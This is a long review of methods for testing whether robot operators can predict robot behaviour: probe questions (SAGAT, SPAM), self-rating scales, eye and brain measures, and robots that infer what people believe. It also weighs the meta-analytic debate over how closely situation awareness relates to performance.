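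Poor explanations seem to have been worse than no explanation. The odds of a correct answer were about 14 times as high with the new explanations as with those the language model wrote from a plain record of the robot's situations and actions. Together, the two estimates imply that the explanations written from the plain record cut the odds to less than a third of what they were with no explanation.

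The researchers' own checks suggest why. Some robots explored every room before dealing with rubble. When the robot's behaviour was ambiguous, explanations based on the plain record identified this strategy in none of 20 cases, while those based on the rules identified it in 18 of 20. The language model's explanations from the plain record reflected an assumption that a rescue robot would start rescuing straight away. People might well make the same assumption, and a fluent explanation that repeated it would make the mistake harder to correct. Participants also could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations, so a manufacturer can't count on operators to catch them.

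#### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

These participants had an explanation of the decision they were predicting. They may have understood that decision without learning how the robot would behave elsewhere, and some explanations nearly state the answer. In one task in *HiBRIDGE* (2026), participants watch clips of a robot talking with two people that end just before the robot intervenes. They then read an explanation of what it does next and work out whom it will address and what kind of remark it will make. The researchers mask those two details in the explanation so that participants can't simply copy them.

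A test can also explain what happened in one situation and ask about another. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants see a task that a team of agents failed on one map, along with an explanation of which conditions were not met, and then predict what will happen on a second map. They answered more questions correctly with the researchers' new explanations than with an older kind. A warehouse tester could do the same by explaining why the robot called for help in aisle 6, then asking what it will do about a pallet in aisle 12 when one other aisle is free.

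### Robots that learn

People can work out the delivery robot's route because the robot has three reward weights and always takes the path with the highest total reward. Robot foundation models are much more complicated. They are general-purpose learned policies that turn an instruction and camera images into movements, and their owners will ask them to do things that nobody has tested.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training judge such requests. They recruited 112 people online and showed them 16 household tasks from real evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, either for the task itself or for a similar one. They then rated the robot's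 ability and watched a video of it succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate.

Participants trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher. They also valued the descriptions of failures. Such descriptions are useful because a success rate of 80 per cent does not show whether the robot will drop the bottle or pick up the wrong one in the other 20 per cent of attempts, and a person standing nearby would prepare differently for each.

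The ratings don't show whether people could predict what the robot would do, because a five-point scale has no right answer. Participants could instead estimate the probability of success, which the tester would score against the recorded attempts, or choose the most likely failure from a list. With a robot this complicated, it may be more realistic to ask people to predict how often it will fail and in what way than to predict its exact path.

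A robot that is still learning is harder to predict, because the person also has to predict what it will learn. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, developed a score for this. In their experiment, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a sudoku-like puzzle with tokens that differed in shape, colour and size. In each round, they showed the robot three tokens and wrote down, in at most ten words, what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens, so three blue ones taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must differ.

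A language model matched each written intention to the concepts that the robot could learn. The mismatch score for a round is

S = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

A score of 0 means the robot learned only what the person intended, and 1 means a complete mismatch or that the robot learned nothing. For example, someone who tries to teach "large" but shows three small tokens gets a 1 if the robot learns only "small".

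The formula does not count concepts that the person intended to teach but the robot did not learn. Suppose a person intends to teach that shapes and colours must both differ, but the robot learns only that colours must differ. The one concept it learned was intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, the score for no mistake. Richter and colleagues give this case a score of 0.5. Dividing by the number of concepts that were intended, learned or both would give that score: 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

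People who got feedback based on the score taught the robot an average of 10.5 of 13 concepts. Those who were told only whether the robot had learned something taught it 9.5, and those who got no feedback from the score taught it 8.9. The difference between the two kinds of feedback only just reached significance in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.1. The advantage of score-based feedback over no feedback is much better supported (p = 0.003).

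The number of concepts taught is still a measure of performance, and a participant could score well by trying many combinations of tokens. Participants' written intentions come closer to testing their mental model of the robot, but what people want a robot to learn may differ from what they expect it to learn, especially when they are experimenting. A tester could ask, "What will the robot learn from these three tokens?", and compare the answer with what the robot learned.

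## Self-ratings, bodily signals and inferred beliefs compared with test answers

To test an operator's knowledge of a robot with probe questions, the tester has to write new questions for each job and usually needs a simulator. The questions also interrupt the operator, which *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes is a problem when SAGAT is used on a public road. Researchers have therefore tried three substitutes: asking operators to rate their own awareness, recording their eyes, heart or brain with sensors, and having the robot estimate what a person knows from what that person has been able to see.

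### The Situation Awareness Rating Technique

The best-known self-rating scale comes from Taylor (1989), in *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*. After a task, the operator answers ten questions on seven-point scales. Three are about the demands of the situation, such as "How changeable is the situation?" Four are about the attention the operator had available, and three about how well they understood what was going on. The score is

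SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

where supply is the available attention. A hectic shift therefore lowers a supervisor's score even if they understand the robot as well as ever. None of the ten questions is about what a particular machine will do.

*The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* shows how much the demand questions can matter. Pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. The table gives their average ratings, with the figures for understanding derived from the others.

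| Part of the score | Flying only | With a second task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 10.1 | 9.4 | −0.7 |
| Demand | 6.3 | 10.7 | −4.4 |
| Supply | 17.7 | 19.3 | +1.6 |
| SART score | 21.5 | 18.0 | −3.5 |

The pilots' awareness score fell mainly because they were busier. The drop in understanding was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). These results fit a common criticism, reported by Green and colleagues, that SART largely measures mental workload.

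### Rating a robot's transparency

Newer scales are about the machine instead of the situation. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). People rate their agreement with 26 statements from 1 to 7. The statements fall into three groups:

- Illegibility, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me".
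- Explainability, such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions".
- Predictability, such as "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves".

The researchers started with 64 statements and used the ratings of 322 people to choose the final 26. Each person saw one of eight picture stories about a robot heading for its charging station. The stories varied in how well the robot explained itself and how legible and predictable its behaviour was. Another 901 people then rated a video of a real robot in English, German or Italian. Those who saw a more transparent version gave ratings about two points higher on average.

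Ratings on the scale clearly change with how a robot presents itself, but it is less clear that the predictability statements measure whether people can predict the robot. In the picture stories, better explanations accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in predictability ratings after excluding the effects of other factors, while more predictable behaviour accounted for about 7 per cent. A robot that explains itself may be easier to predict, or people may just feel that it is. No participant had to predict what the robot would do, so the results can't separate these possibilities.

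The timing of the ratings adds to the doubt, because people rated the robot in the video after seeing it reach its goal, and events often seem predictable once they have happened. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the less transparent robot still got clearly lower predictability ratings.

### Feeling aware of what a system is doing

The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale is much shorter, with six statements, two each on how well people feel able to perceive, understand and predict what a system does with information. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, tested it on 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 users of the music service Spotify. People's answers to the six statements were highly consistent with one another, and those with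 higher scores tended to trust the system more (correlations of 0.53 and 0.30).

The Spotify users also filled in a plain-language version, with statements such as "I am aware of how the system reacts to a change in information". Their scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.52, which is low for two scales meant to measure the same thing. People who like engaging with technology scored higher on the plain-language version, and Schrills and colleagues suspect that its "I" statements led people to rate themselves as well as the system. A supervisor who likes technology might therefore report a good understanding of any robot.

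Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues used the SIPA scale with a real robot in *Mirror Eyes* (2025). The robot has two arms and a screen for a face, and its eyes can display a mirror image of whatever it is looking at. Thirty-three people asked it to put a bottle or spray can on a red or white plate, and said "stop" if they saw a mistake. In two of every three tasks, the researchers had it pick up the wrong object or choose the wrong plate. Each person worked with the mirrored eyes and with plain ones, and nobody told them what the eyes were for.

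The average SIPA score was 4.9 with mirrored eyes and 3.42 with plain ones. People also stopped the robot's mistakes earlier, after an average of 9.47 seconds instead of 10.32. The earlier stops are better evidence than the ratings alone, because a person who says "stop" before the arm moves towards the wrong plate has probably predicted where it will go.

Stopping times can understate what people foresee. With mirrored eyes, most participants seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate, but waited for the arm to move before they spoke. A few stopped it about ten seconds earlier than anyone did with plain eyes. Asking "Which plate will it use?" while the robot was looking at a plate could have separated people who didn't know from people who were waiting to be sure.

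The rise in SIPA scores may also partly reflect how much people liked the mirrored eyes. People's ratings of how enjoyable and interesting the robot was rose from 0.08 to 1.67 on a scale from −3 to +3.

### Do ratings agree with probe answers?

*The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2020) reviewed studies that used both subjective and objective measures. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), most of these studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores from SAGAT or SPAM, though some found moderate correlations. Results for two other scales, designed for aircrews and infantry, were inconsistent. A scale for train drivers correlated with SAGAT in a single study.

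According to Endsley, people's ratings reflect their confidence and workload more than their awareness. Studies have found that SART scores correlate with scores on a standard workload questionnaire, and that people who rate their awareness highly tend to be confident. In one study using QUASA, the true-or-false technique that records both accuracy and confidence, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Outcomes can also affect ratings. A supervisor whose shift went well may conclude that they understood the robot, although its tasks may simply have been easy that day.

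A more basic problem is that people can't rate their own knowledge accurately unless they know what they are missing. A supervisor who has never heard that the robot's sensor misses low pallets has no reason to lower their rating, but a test question about a low pallet would reveal the gap.

Still, a lack of significant correlations doesn't show that ratings and knowledge are unrelated. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

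observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of test)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and a short test has a reliability of 0.4. The expected observed correlation is then 0.28. A correlation must be about 0.36 to be significant in a study of 30 people, so most studies like this would miss a real relationship. Even a true correlation of 0.5 would mean that ratings account for only a quarter of the variation in awareness, which is too little to decide whether a particular supervisor is ready to work with the robot.

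Ratings that follow workload may sometimes match awareness only because awareness also changes with workload. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles in an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. A workload rating would give a rough idea of awareness in a task like that, but it could mislead a manufacturer whose new display reduces workload by hiding what the robot is about to do.

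### What ratings are good for

Ratings are more useful for measuring people's attitudes, such as whether they will accept a robot. In the TOROS video study, people who saw the more transparent robot trusted its performance more (by 0.73 standard deviations), were more willing to accept it (0.44) and felt less anxious about it (0.30). A supervisor who finds a robot mysterious may keep stopping it or refuse to work with it, even if they can answer every question about its policy.

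This evidence is limited because trust and acceptance were also ratings, and nobody in the study had to rely on the robot. Trust questionnaires can also overlap with ratings of understanding. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists a 19-item trust questionnaire that includes "The system reacts unpredictably" and "I was able to understand why things happened". If people who feel they understand a robot score higher on this questionnaire, part of the reason is that it also measures that feeling.

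Schrills and colleagues suggest comparing SIPA ratings with performance to find people who misjudge their own awareness. For a warehouse robot, a tester could look for supervisors who say they can easily predict it but get the pallet questions wrong.

### Eyes, hearts and brains

*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* notes that people usually give ratings after a task, so the ratings miss changes during it. Sensors can record continuously without questioning the operator. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, found that eye tracking was the most common method. In some studies, awareness scores correlated with behaviour that people consciously control, such as where they look and for how long. Evidence for heart measures was mixed, and the few studies of brain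 activity all had positive results.

Ten of the studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four of these found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Even those four results may overstate the relationship, because testing several measures increases the chance of finding a significant correlation by luck.

Eye tracking also mostly concerns perception, the first level of awareness. A supervisor who never looks at the pallet probably doesn't know it is there, but one who stares at it for twenty seconds may still not know that the robot will reroute ten seconds later.

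*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of recording brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen. The researchers had EEG data from 29 people and fNIRS data from 24, including 18 people who had both. Participants did several computer tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and in a fourth condition they only monitored automation. The researchers measured their awareness with SAGAT.

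An EEG measure called the engagement index predicted the SAGAT scores. Such an index usually compares fast brain waves, which are stronger when people are alert, with slower ones. In this study, the index still predicted awareness after the researchers controlled for workload, task difficulty, performance and differences between people, so it measured more than workload. The fNIRS signal did not correlate with awareness.

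Awareness scores were about half as high when people only monitored the automation, which is close to what many robot supervisors do all day. EEG readings distinguished monitoring from active work with 76 per cent accuracy. But three of the four conditions involved active work, so unless the researchers balanced the two categories, labelling every case "active" would be about 75 per cent accurate.

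Even a perfect engagement index could not show what a supervisor expects a robot to do. Two equally alert supervisors would have the same index even if one expected the robot to wait and the other expected it to reroute. The index could be useful for detecting lapses in a supervisor's attention or for choosing when to ask a question.

### Robots that infer what a person knows

A robot could also estimate a person's beliefs by tracking what they have seen. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated house in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. A person leaves the house tidy and returns to find most of the objects moved. A robot with a camera follows the person from room to room. It keeps one map of where the objects are and another of where the person probably believes the objects are. Each time the robot sees the person, it estimates their path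 since the last sighting and which objects they would have seen on the way, then updates those objects on the second map.

The robot's estimate of where the person thought each object was was off by about 0.36 metres on average, which is accurate enough to tell someone that the frying pan has moved to another room. The researchers also had a language model use the two maps to pick out objects that the person was wrong about and needed for a task such as cooking. With the most cautious method, 77 per cent of the objects it picked were relevant, but it found only 41 per cent of the relevant ones.

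However, the person was simulated too. They noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs in the same way as the robot, so the experiment shows that the robot can reconstruct an ideal observer's beliefs. Real people overlook and forget things. Kolb and colleagues note that nobody has yet collected real people's answers to awareness questions in a realistic home or workplace, which researchers would need for a proper check.

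An earlier experiment did use real answers, in a much simpler setting. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) had 30 people make soup with a simulated robot in a computer game where they could see only part of the kitchen. The game stopped every 30 seconds, and they answered two questions, such as how many more soups they could make. A program then predicted each person's answers from what they had been able to see.

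The program's predictions agreed with people's answers 55 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the kitchen. People's answers agreed with the true state of the game almost as often, so the program did little better than if it had assumed that people always knew the true state. People could usually have seen what mattered, and their mistakes seem to have come from not noticing, understanding or remembering it. Replacing the program's handwritten rules with a language model gave similar results.

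Neither experiment included questions about what the robot would do next. To predict a person's answer to such a question, a robot would need two estimates:

expected action = π̂(ŝ)

Here ŝ is the situation as the person understands it, and π̂ is the policy the person believes the robot follows. Both experiments concern ŝ. A warehouse robot with this ability might infer that its supervisor hasn't seen the pallet, but that would not show whether the supervisor has heard of the thirty-second rule.

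A robot could estimate π̂ by applying Lee and colleagues' model of what people learn from demonstrations to a record of the behaviour its supervisor has watched, then combining the result with a record of what the supervisor can see now. Researchers would still have to check the estimates against the supervisor's own predictions, so they would need probe questions at least while they developed the method.

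### When nobody can stop the work

Armed forces put most new systems through a final operational test, with realistic missions, before issuing them to troops. Freezing a mission would spoil the realism and could be dangerous, so testers have to ask probe questions in a simulator or during a separate excursion with planned pauses. If a system might affect awareness but is not meant to improve it, Green and colleagues think a well-checked rating scale may be enough. They also advise testers to use few questionnaires and to remember that people's memories of a mission may be distorted, because missions can be long and tiring.

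Organisers of large exercises can sometimes question participants while the exercise is running. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's screen at two set times a day. To write suitable questions, the organisers needed to know in advance what would be happening at those times. The fixed times also let staff prepare.

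An expert can also watch the operator and rate their awareness. This doesn't interrupt anyone, and there is some evidence that ratings on one such scale, for infantry leaders, agree with probe answers. But observers can rate only what they see. If a supervisor stands quietly while the robot waits in front of a pallet, the observer can't tell whether the supervisor knows the robot is about to reroute. Testers also have to adapt the scale for each new job, which takes much of the same preparation as writing questions.

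Green and colleagues also propose using reports that soldiers already make. Commanders list the information they most need about the enemy and the surroundings, and units report it during the mission. Testers who know the facts can score how many of the listed items a unit reported, how many reports were correct and how long they took. For example, they could count how many of 50 known items a sensor operator reported. Nobody has yet validated this as a measure of awareness, and a missing report may mean that the operator was busy rather than unaware.

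The reports in this proposal are about the enemy and the surroundings, but a tester could adapt the idea for robots. For example, warehouse supervisors might have to radio nearby workers before a stopped robot moves and tell them where it will go. The tester could then compare the calls made before the robot's display shows its plan with the robot's log.

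## What reviews and meta-analyses show about the validity of the tests

Most of the evidence about SAGAT and SPAM comes from studies of pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers. Researchers who have pooled these studies disagree about how well the tests predict performance. Some critics also doubt that situation awareness is a useful concept.

A test of operator understanding is valid if its scores reflect what operators know about the robot. Researchers often check this by seeing whether the scores predict something the knowledge should affect, such as performance. The test is sensitive if scores differ when understanding differs, for example between supervisors who know the warehouse robot's thirty-second rule and supervisors who don't. It is reliable if a supervisor whose knowledge hasn't changed gets about the same score on a second, equivalent test. A reliable test may still be invalid,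 because a supervisor who answers "waiting" to every question will get a similar score each time.

### Endsley's review of 243 studies

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT, SPAM and their variants across 243 studies. It found a sensitivity of 94 per cent for SAGAT, 64 per cent for SPAM and 73 per cent for real-time probes, which, like SPAM queries, are questions put to operators while they work. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

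Endsley also found that SPAM interfered with operators' work in 40 per cent of the studies she examined, and that its results were confounded with workload. She concluded that SAGAT neither disrupted operators nor relied too heavily on their memory. Endsley devised SAGAT, so she was comparing her own test with a rival.

The main objection to Endsley's review concerns its method. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that she gave a paper the full score for predicting performance if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. A paper scored zero only if none of its correlations came close to significance.

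Papers that report many correlations will therefore nearly always score well. If each correlation has a probability δ of being significant and a paper reports k of them, the probability of at least one significant result is

1 − (1 − δ)^k

The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation were 0.29, each result would have a 41 per cent chance of being significant, so the paper would have a 79 per cent chance of the full score. Even with no true relationship, a paper would get the full score 14 per cent of the time with three correlations and 40 per cent of the time with ten. These calculations treat the results as independent.

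Endsley estimated the strength of the relationship by averaging only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which gave 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to count as nearly significant by her standard, so no study of that size could contribute a lower value to the average, even if the true correlation was smaller. Bakdash and colleagues analysed all 241 correlations reported in detail by 38 of the papers she reviewed, including the just over half that she had excluded, and the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

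Endsley's reason for the filter was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". This is fair, since nobody would expect a supervisor's knowledge of the robot's battery level to predict collisions. But researchers have to decide which measures are relevant before they see the results. If they treat a correlation as relevant because it is significant, they can't find evidence against the theory.

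Bakdash and colleagues say that the sensitivity scores rest on the same at-least-one rule, which is generous. In Qu and colleagues' experiment with the robot dog, the augmented reality display improved only one of six awareness scores, but that would have been enough for the highest sensitivity score. The 94 per cent figure therefore suggests that SAGAT can usually detect some difference between groups, but a tester who needs to detect a difference in one particular kind of knowledge, such as what the robot will do about a pallet, can expect a lower success rate.

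The evidence that SAGAT doesn't disrupt operators is also weaker than it seems, because Endsley treated non-significant results as showing no effect. Small studies often miss real effects, and her own experiment with six fighter pilots could have missed one. The evidence that SPAM can disrupt operators is stronger, since disruption found in 40 per cent of studies, most of them small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

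### How closely awareness and performance are related

The 38 papers were a convenient sample for criticising Endsley's method, not the result of a systematic search. The same research group did a full search for *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021, *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*). They collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten ways of measuring awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, little changed from the 0.24 in a 2020 preprint of the analysis, which had 492 correlations from 38 papers.

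For the larger analysis, the researchers also replaced missing results with estimated values, according to the documentation of the published dataset, *dat.bakdash2021* (2022). Leaving these results out makes the relationship between awareness and performance look stronger than it is. Some papers report that a correlation was not significant without giving the figure, or measure awareness and performance but don't report how they were related. In the sample of 38 papers, the researchers had found 139 such results in 14 papers.

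Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The table shows how often, in a randomly chosen pair of operators, the one with the higher awareness score also performs better. It assumes that both measures follow normal curves.

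| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variation explained | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bottom of the plausible range | 2% | 45% of pairs |
| 0.26 | Average of all 678 results | 7% | 58% of pairs |
| 0.46 | Average of Endsley's selected results | 21% | 65% of pairs |
| 0.60 | Top of the plausible range | 36% | 70% of pairs |

A manager who used a typical awareness test to pick the better of two supervisors would be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

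Bakdash and colleagues expect individual results to fall between −0.15 and 0.60. The range is wide mainly because the relationship itself differs between studies, and they could not explain most of these differences. People who know more about the situation seem to perform much better in some tasks, but may do no better, or slightly worse, in others.

The researchers therefore doubt that a display or training course that raises awareness will improve performance much. Suppose a new display raises supervisors' awareness scores by half a standard deviation, a respectable result. Even if the correlation exists entirely because awareness improves performance, the expected gain in performance is only 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain. This may partly explain why the decision trees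 in the Minecraft experiments helped people answer questions about the robot but not build faster with it.

Awareness and performance scores could also be correlated because workload affects both. In the inspection task with unmanned vehicles that Endsley and colleagues studied, awareness fell as workload rose. If a heavy workload also makes people perform worse, the two scores will fall together even when the loss of awareness doesn't worsen performance.

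### The case for a stronger link

Defenders of situation awareness reply that nobody should expect a high correlation, because performance also depends on people's decisions, skill and workload. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept and separates awareness from choosing and acting. For example, two supervisors may both foresee that the robot is about to move, but one sends a worker into the aisle anyway because an order is late. The 1990 air-combat study that Endsley and Jones reported fits this reply, since awareness was related to performance only among pilots who were able to use it.

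Some arithmetic shows how far this reply can go. Suppose awareness is one of four independent influences on performance, all equally important. It then explains a quarter of the variation, so its true correlation with performance is 0.5. Random error lowers the correlation that researchers observe, just as it does when they compare self-ratings with probe answers. If the awareness test has a reliability of 0.45 and the performance measure 0.6, the expected result is

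0.5 × √(0.45 × 0.6) = 0.26

An average of 0.26 could therefore mean that awareness is quite important but the tests contain a lot of random error. It could equally mean that awareness matters little and the tests are accurate. Without good figures for the tests' reliability, we can't tell which is closer to the truth. The distinction makes no difference to the manager choosing between two supervisors, because the manager has only the test scores, including their random error.

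The relationship between awareness and performance may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found for teams in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a curved relationship. For example, knowing that the warehouse robot may start moving without warning could prevent most accidents, while also knowing its exact waiting time might add very little.

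The reply is weak because it can explain away almost any result. If a study finds no relationship, a defender can say that the participants lacked skill or were too busy. To avoid this, researchers can state in advance which answers should predict which outcomes. For example, they might predict that supervisors who wrongly expect the robot to keep waiting will send workers into its path more often than supervisors who expect it to reroute. If a large enough experiment found otherwise, that would count against the theory.

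### Two reviews from 2026

In *Human Factors*, Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews of awareness measures. SAGAT had the widest evidence of validity, but for most tools there was little evidence of any kind about how well they measure awareness. SAGAT's lead is partly due to how often researchers have used it, which has given them more chances to check its validity. Green and colleagues note that the US military's operational testing has no standard method for measuring awareness, even though the systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve it.

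*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. It found a moderate positive relationship between awareness and task performance. This may be close to the relationship that Bakdash and colleagues called "weak", since researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, and Bakdash and colleagues themselves described 0.29 as medium.

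Most of the *Ergonomics* analysis is about what awareness depends on. Of the seven factors it examined, the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness. A supervisor's score may therefore depend as much on the job as on the supervisor. If a company's warehouse staff score higher than its delivery staff, who took a different test, that doesn't show that the warehouse staff understand their robots better.

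### Whether situation awareness is one thing

Critics offer a more basic explanation, that the results vary so much because "situation awareness" may be a label for many different things. *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), an editorial introducing a debate on the subject, traces this criticism to the 1990s. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots lose track of what their automation is doing, thought it "futile" to look for the most important contents of situation awareness, because the meaning of any piece of information depends on its context.

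Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error, went further in 2004 and called situation awareness a folk model, a common-sense idea that seems to explain events but doesn't. If the warehouse robot hits a worker, investigators might conclude that the supervisor had lost situation awareness. But if their only evidence is the accident, they have just described the accident again. Dekker later added that the term encourages people to blame the operator and ignore faults in the system.

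Endsley rejected both charges in the same debate. She argued that situation awareness is a distinct concept with a theory behind it, that it helps identify ways to improve a system's design, and that using it doesn't imply blaming the operator. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she reviewed the criticisms of her model and attributed them to misunderstandings.

The charge of circularity is much weaker against a scored probe question than against an accident report. If a supervisor says during a freeze that the robot will keep waiting when it was about to reroute, the tester has found an error, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The tester can then ask a second question to find out whether the supervisor needs training or a better display, and neither remedy depends on claiming that the supervisor "lost" something called awareness.

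Sarter and Woods's objection is harder to answer. If the important information depends on the context, a total score combines answers that may be barely related, and averaging correlations across driving, air combat and air traffic control mixes different kinds of knowledge. Testers can limit the problem by writing questions for one job and reporting a separate score for each kind of question, but each score is then based on fewer answers.

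#### Awareness as a property of the whole system

Supporters of distributed situation awareness accept much of Dekker's criticism but keep the concept. They hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines. Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) argue in *Broken components versus broken systems* that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On this view, the knowledge needed to run the warehouse is spread across the supervisor, the workers, the robot's map and the displays, and each part must get the information it needs in time.

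Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, illustrate this with the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed, so the automation lost that information and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't know why it had disconnected, what control inputs were needed, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling. A test of the pilots' knowledge would have found these gaps, but it would not have traced them to the ice or to what the cockpit displays did not show.

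Stanton and colleagues also question whether better awareness always means a closer match with the facts. Experts group information and keep a simpler picture than novices do, and different pictures may support equally good performance. An expert supervisor might remember only that "aisle 6 is fine" and fail a question about how many robots are in it. This is a good reason to leave out questions about details the operator doesn't need. It is a weaker objection to asking what the robot will do next, because a supervisor who is about to send someone into the aisle needs the right answer even if their picture of the rest of the warehouse is simple.

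Stanton and colleagues call the claim that machines can have situation awareness particularly controversial, and Endsley disputes it. A tester doesn't have to take a side. Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing a model to suit the problem, and questioning a supervisor individually is suited to testing whether that person can predict the robot. Finding out whether the warehouse as a whole is safe also requires checking whether the robot's map is correct and whether a warning from the supervisor reaches the worker in time.

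### What carries over to robots

Very little of the pooled evidence concerns robots. In the examples that accompany Bakdash and colleagues' dataset, researchers tested whether drivers knew their current speed and whether air traffic controllers knew the positions and headings of aircraft. They compared these answers with the number of collisions and with experts' ratings of how well the controllers managed conflicts. A driver can know the car's speed without being able to predict what a machine will do. Answering questions about a robot's next action requires projection, the level of awareness that Wickens singles out as important and difficult.

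Some robot studies measure both awareness and performance. In their swarm experiment, Wattearachchi and colleagues found that better awareness went with better performance. The correlation was 0.61, just above the range that Bakdash and colleagues consider plausible. Other researchers would probably find a weaker relationship if they repeated the experiment.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes an experiment in which 66 people worked with unmanned ground vehicles, reviewed their performance and tried again. The researchers stopped each trial five times to ask participants about their perception, comprehension and projection for every vehicle. Performance improved significantly after the review, and the researchers concluded that people also understood the mission better. Practice could explain some of the improvement,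 since everyone was on their second attempt. To link understanding with performance, the researchers would need to show that the people whose awareness improved most also gained most in performance.

They also expressed each person's improvement in awareness as a percentage of their first score. Someone who rises from 10 to 15 points out of 30 improves by 50 per cent, while someone who rises from 20 to 25 improves by 25 per cent, although both answer five more questions correctly. A correlation based on these percentages would partly reflect how low people's first scores were.

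*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compares the same kind of teamwork in virtual and physical settings, which matters because much of the other evidence comes from simulators. The researchers paused each trial four times and asked two questions at each pause. They measured performance by how long rooms stayed under a hacker's control and how long a server stayed overheated. With only eight answers per trial, the test score is rough. A person with a 75 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would average six correct answers but could easily get five or seven by luck, and this random error would weaken any correlation between the score and performance.

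The lessons about method apply to robots better than the correlation of 0.26. A study needs about 115 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, nearly five times as many as the typical study covered by Bakdash and colleagues' critique had. The correlation will probably depend on how much the robot leaves to its supervisor, so to test whether understanding helps, researchers need to include situations in which the robot will do the wrong thing unless the supervisor anticipates the mistake and intervenes.

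## How far a test score extends to situations that were not tested

Situations in which a robot goes wrong unless its supervisor intervenes are uncommon at work, and adding them to a test will usually lower the scores. In Lee and colleagues' grid worlds, people drew the right route in 86 per cent of easy questions, 71 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones. If 80 per cent of a test's questions were easy, 10 per cent medium and 10 per cent hard, the same people would average

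0.8 × 86 + 0.1 × 71 + 0.1 × 40 ≈ 80 per cent

If 80 per cent of the questions were hard and 10 per cent were of each of the other two kinds, they would average about 48 per cent. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the average person would pass the first test and fail the second, despite knowing the same amount about the robot.

A tester can reduce this problem by scoring each kind of situation separately, then weighting the scores by how often each kind occurs where the operator works. The table shows this calculation for an invented warehouse supervisor.

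| Situation | Correct answers | Share of situations in a tidy warehouse | Share in a cluttered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 98% | 95% | 70% |
| Pallet that the sensor detects | 80% | 4.5% | 25% |
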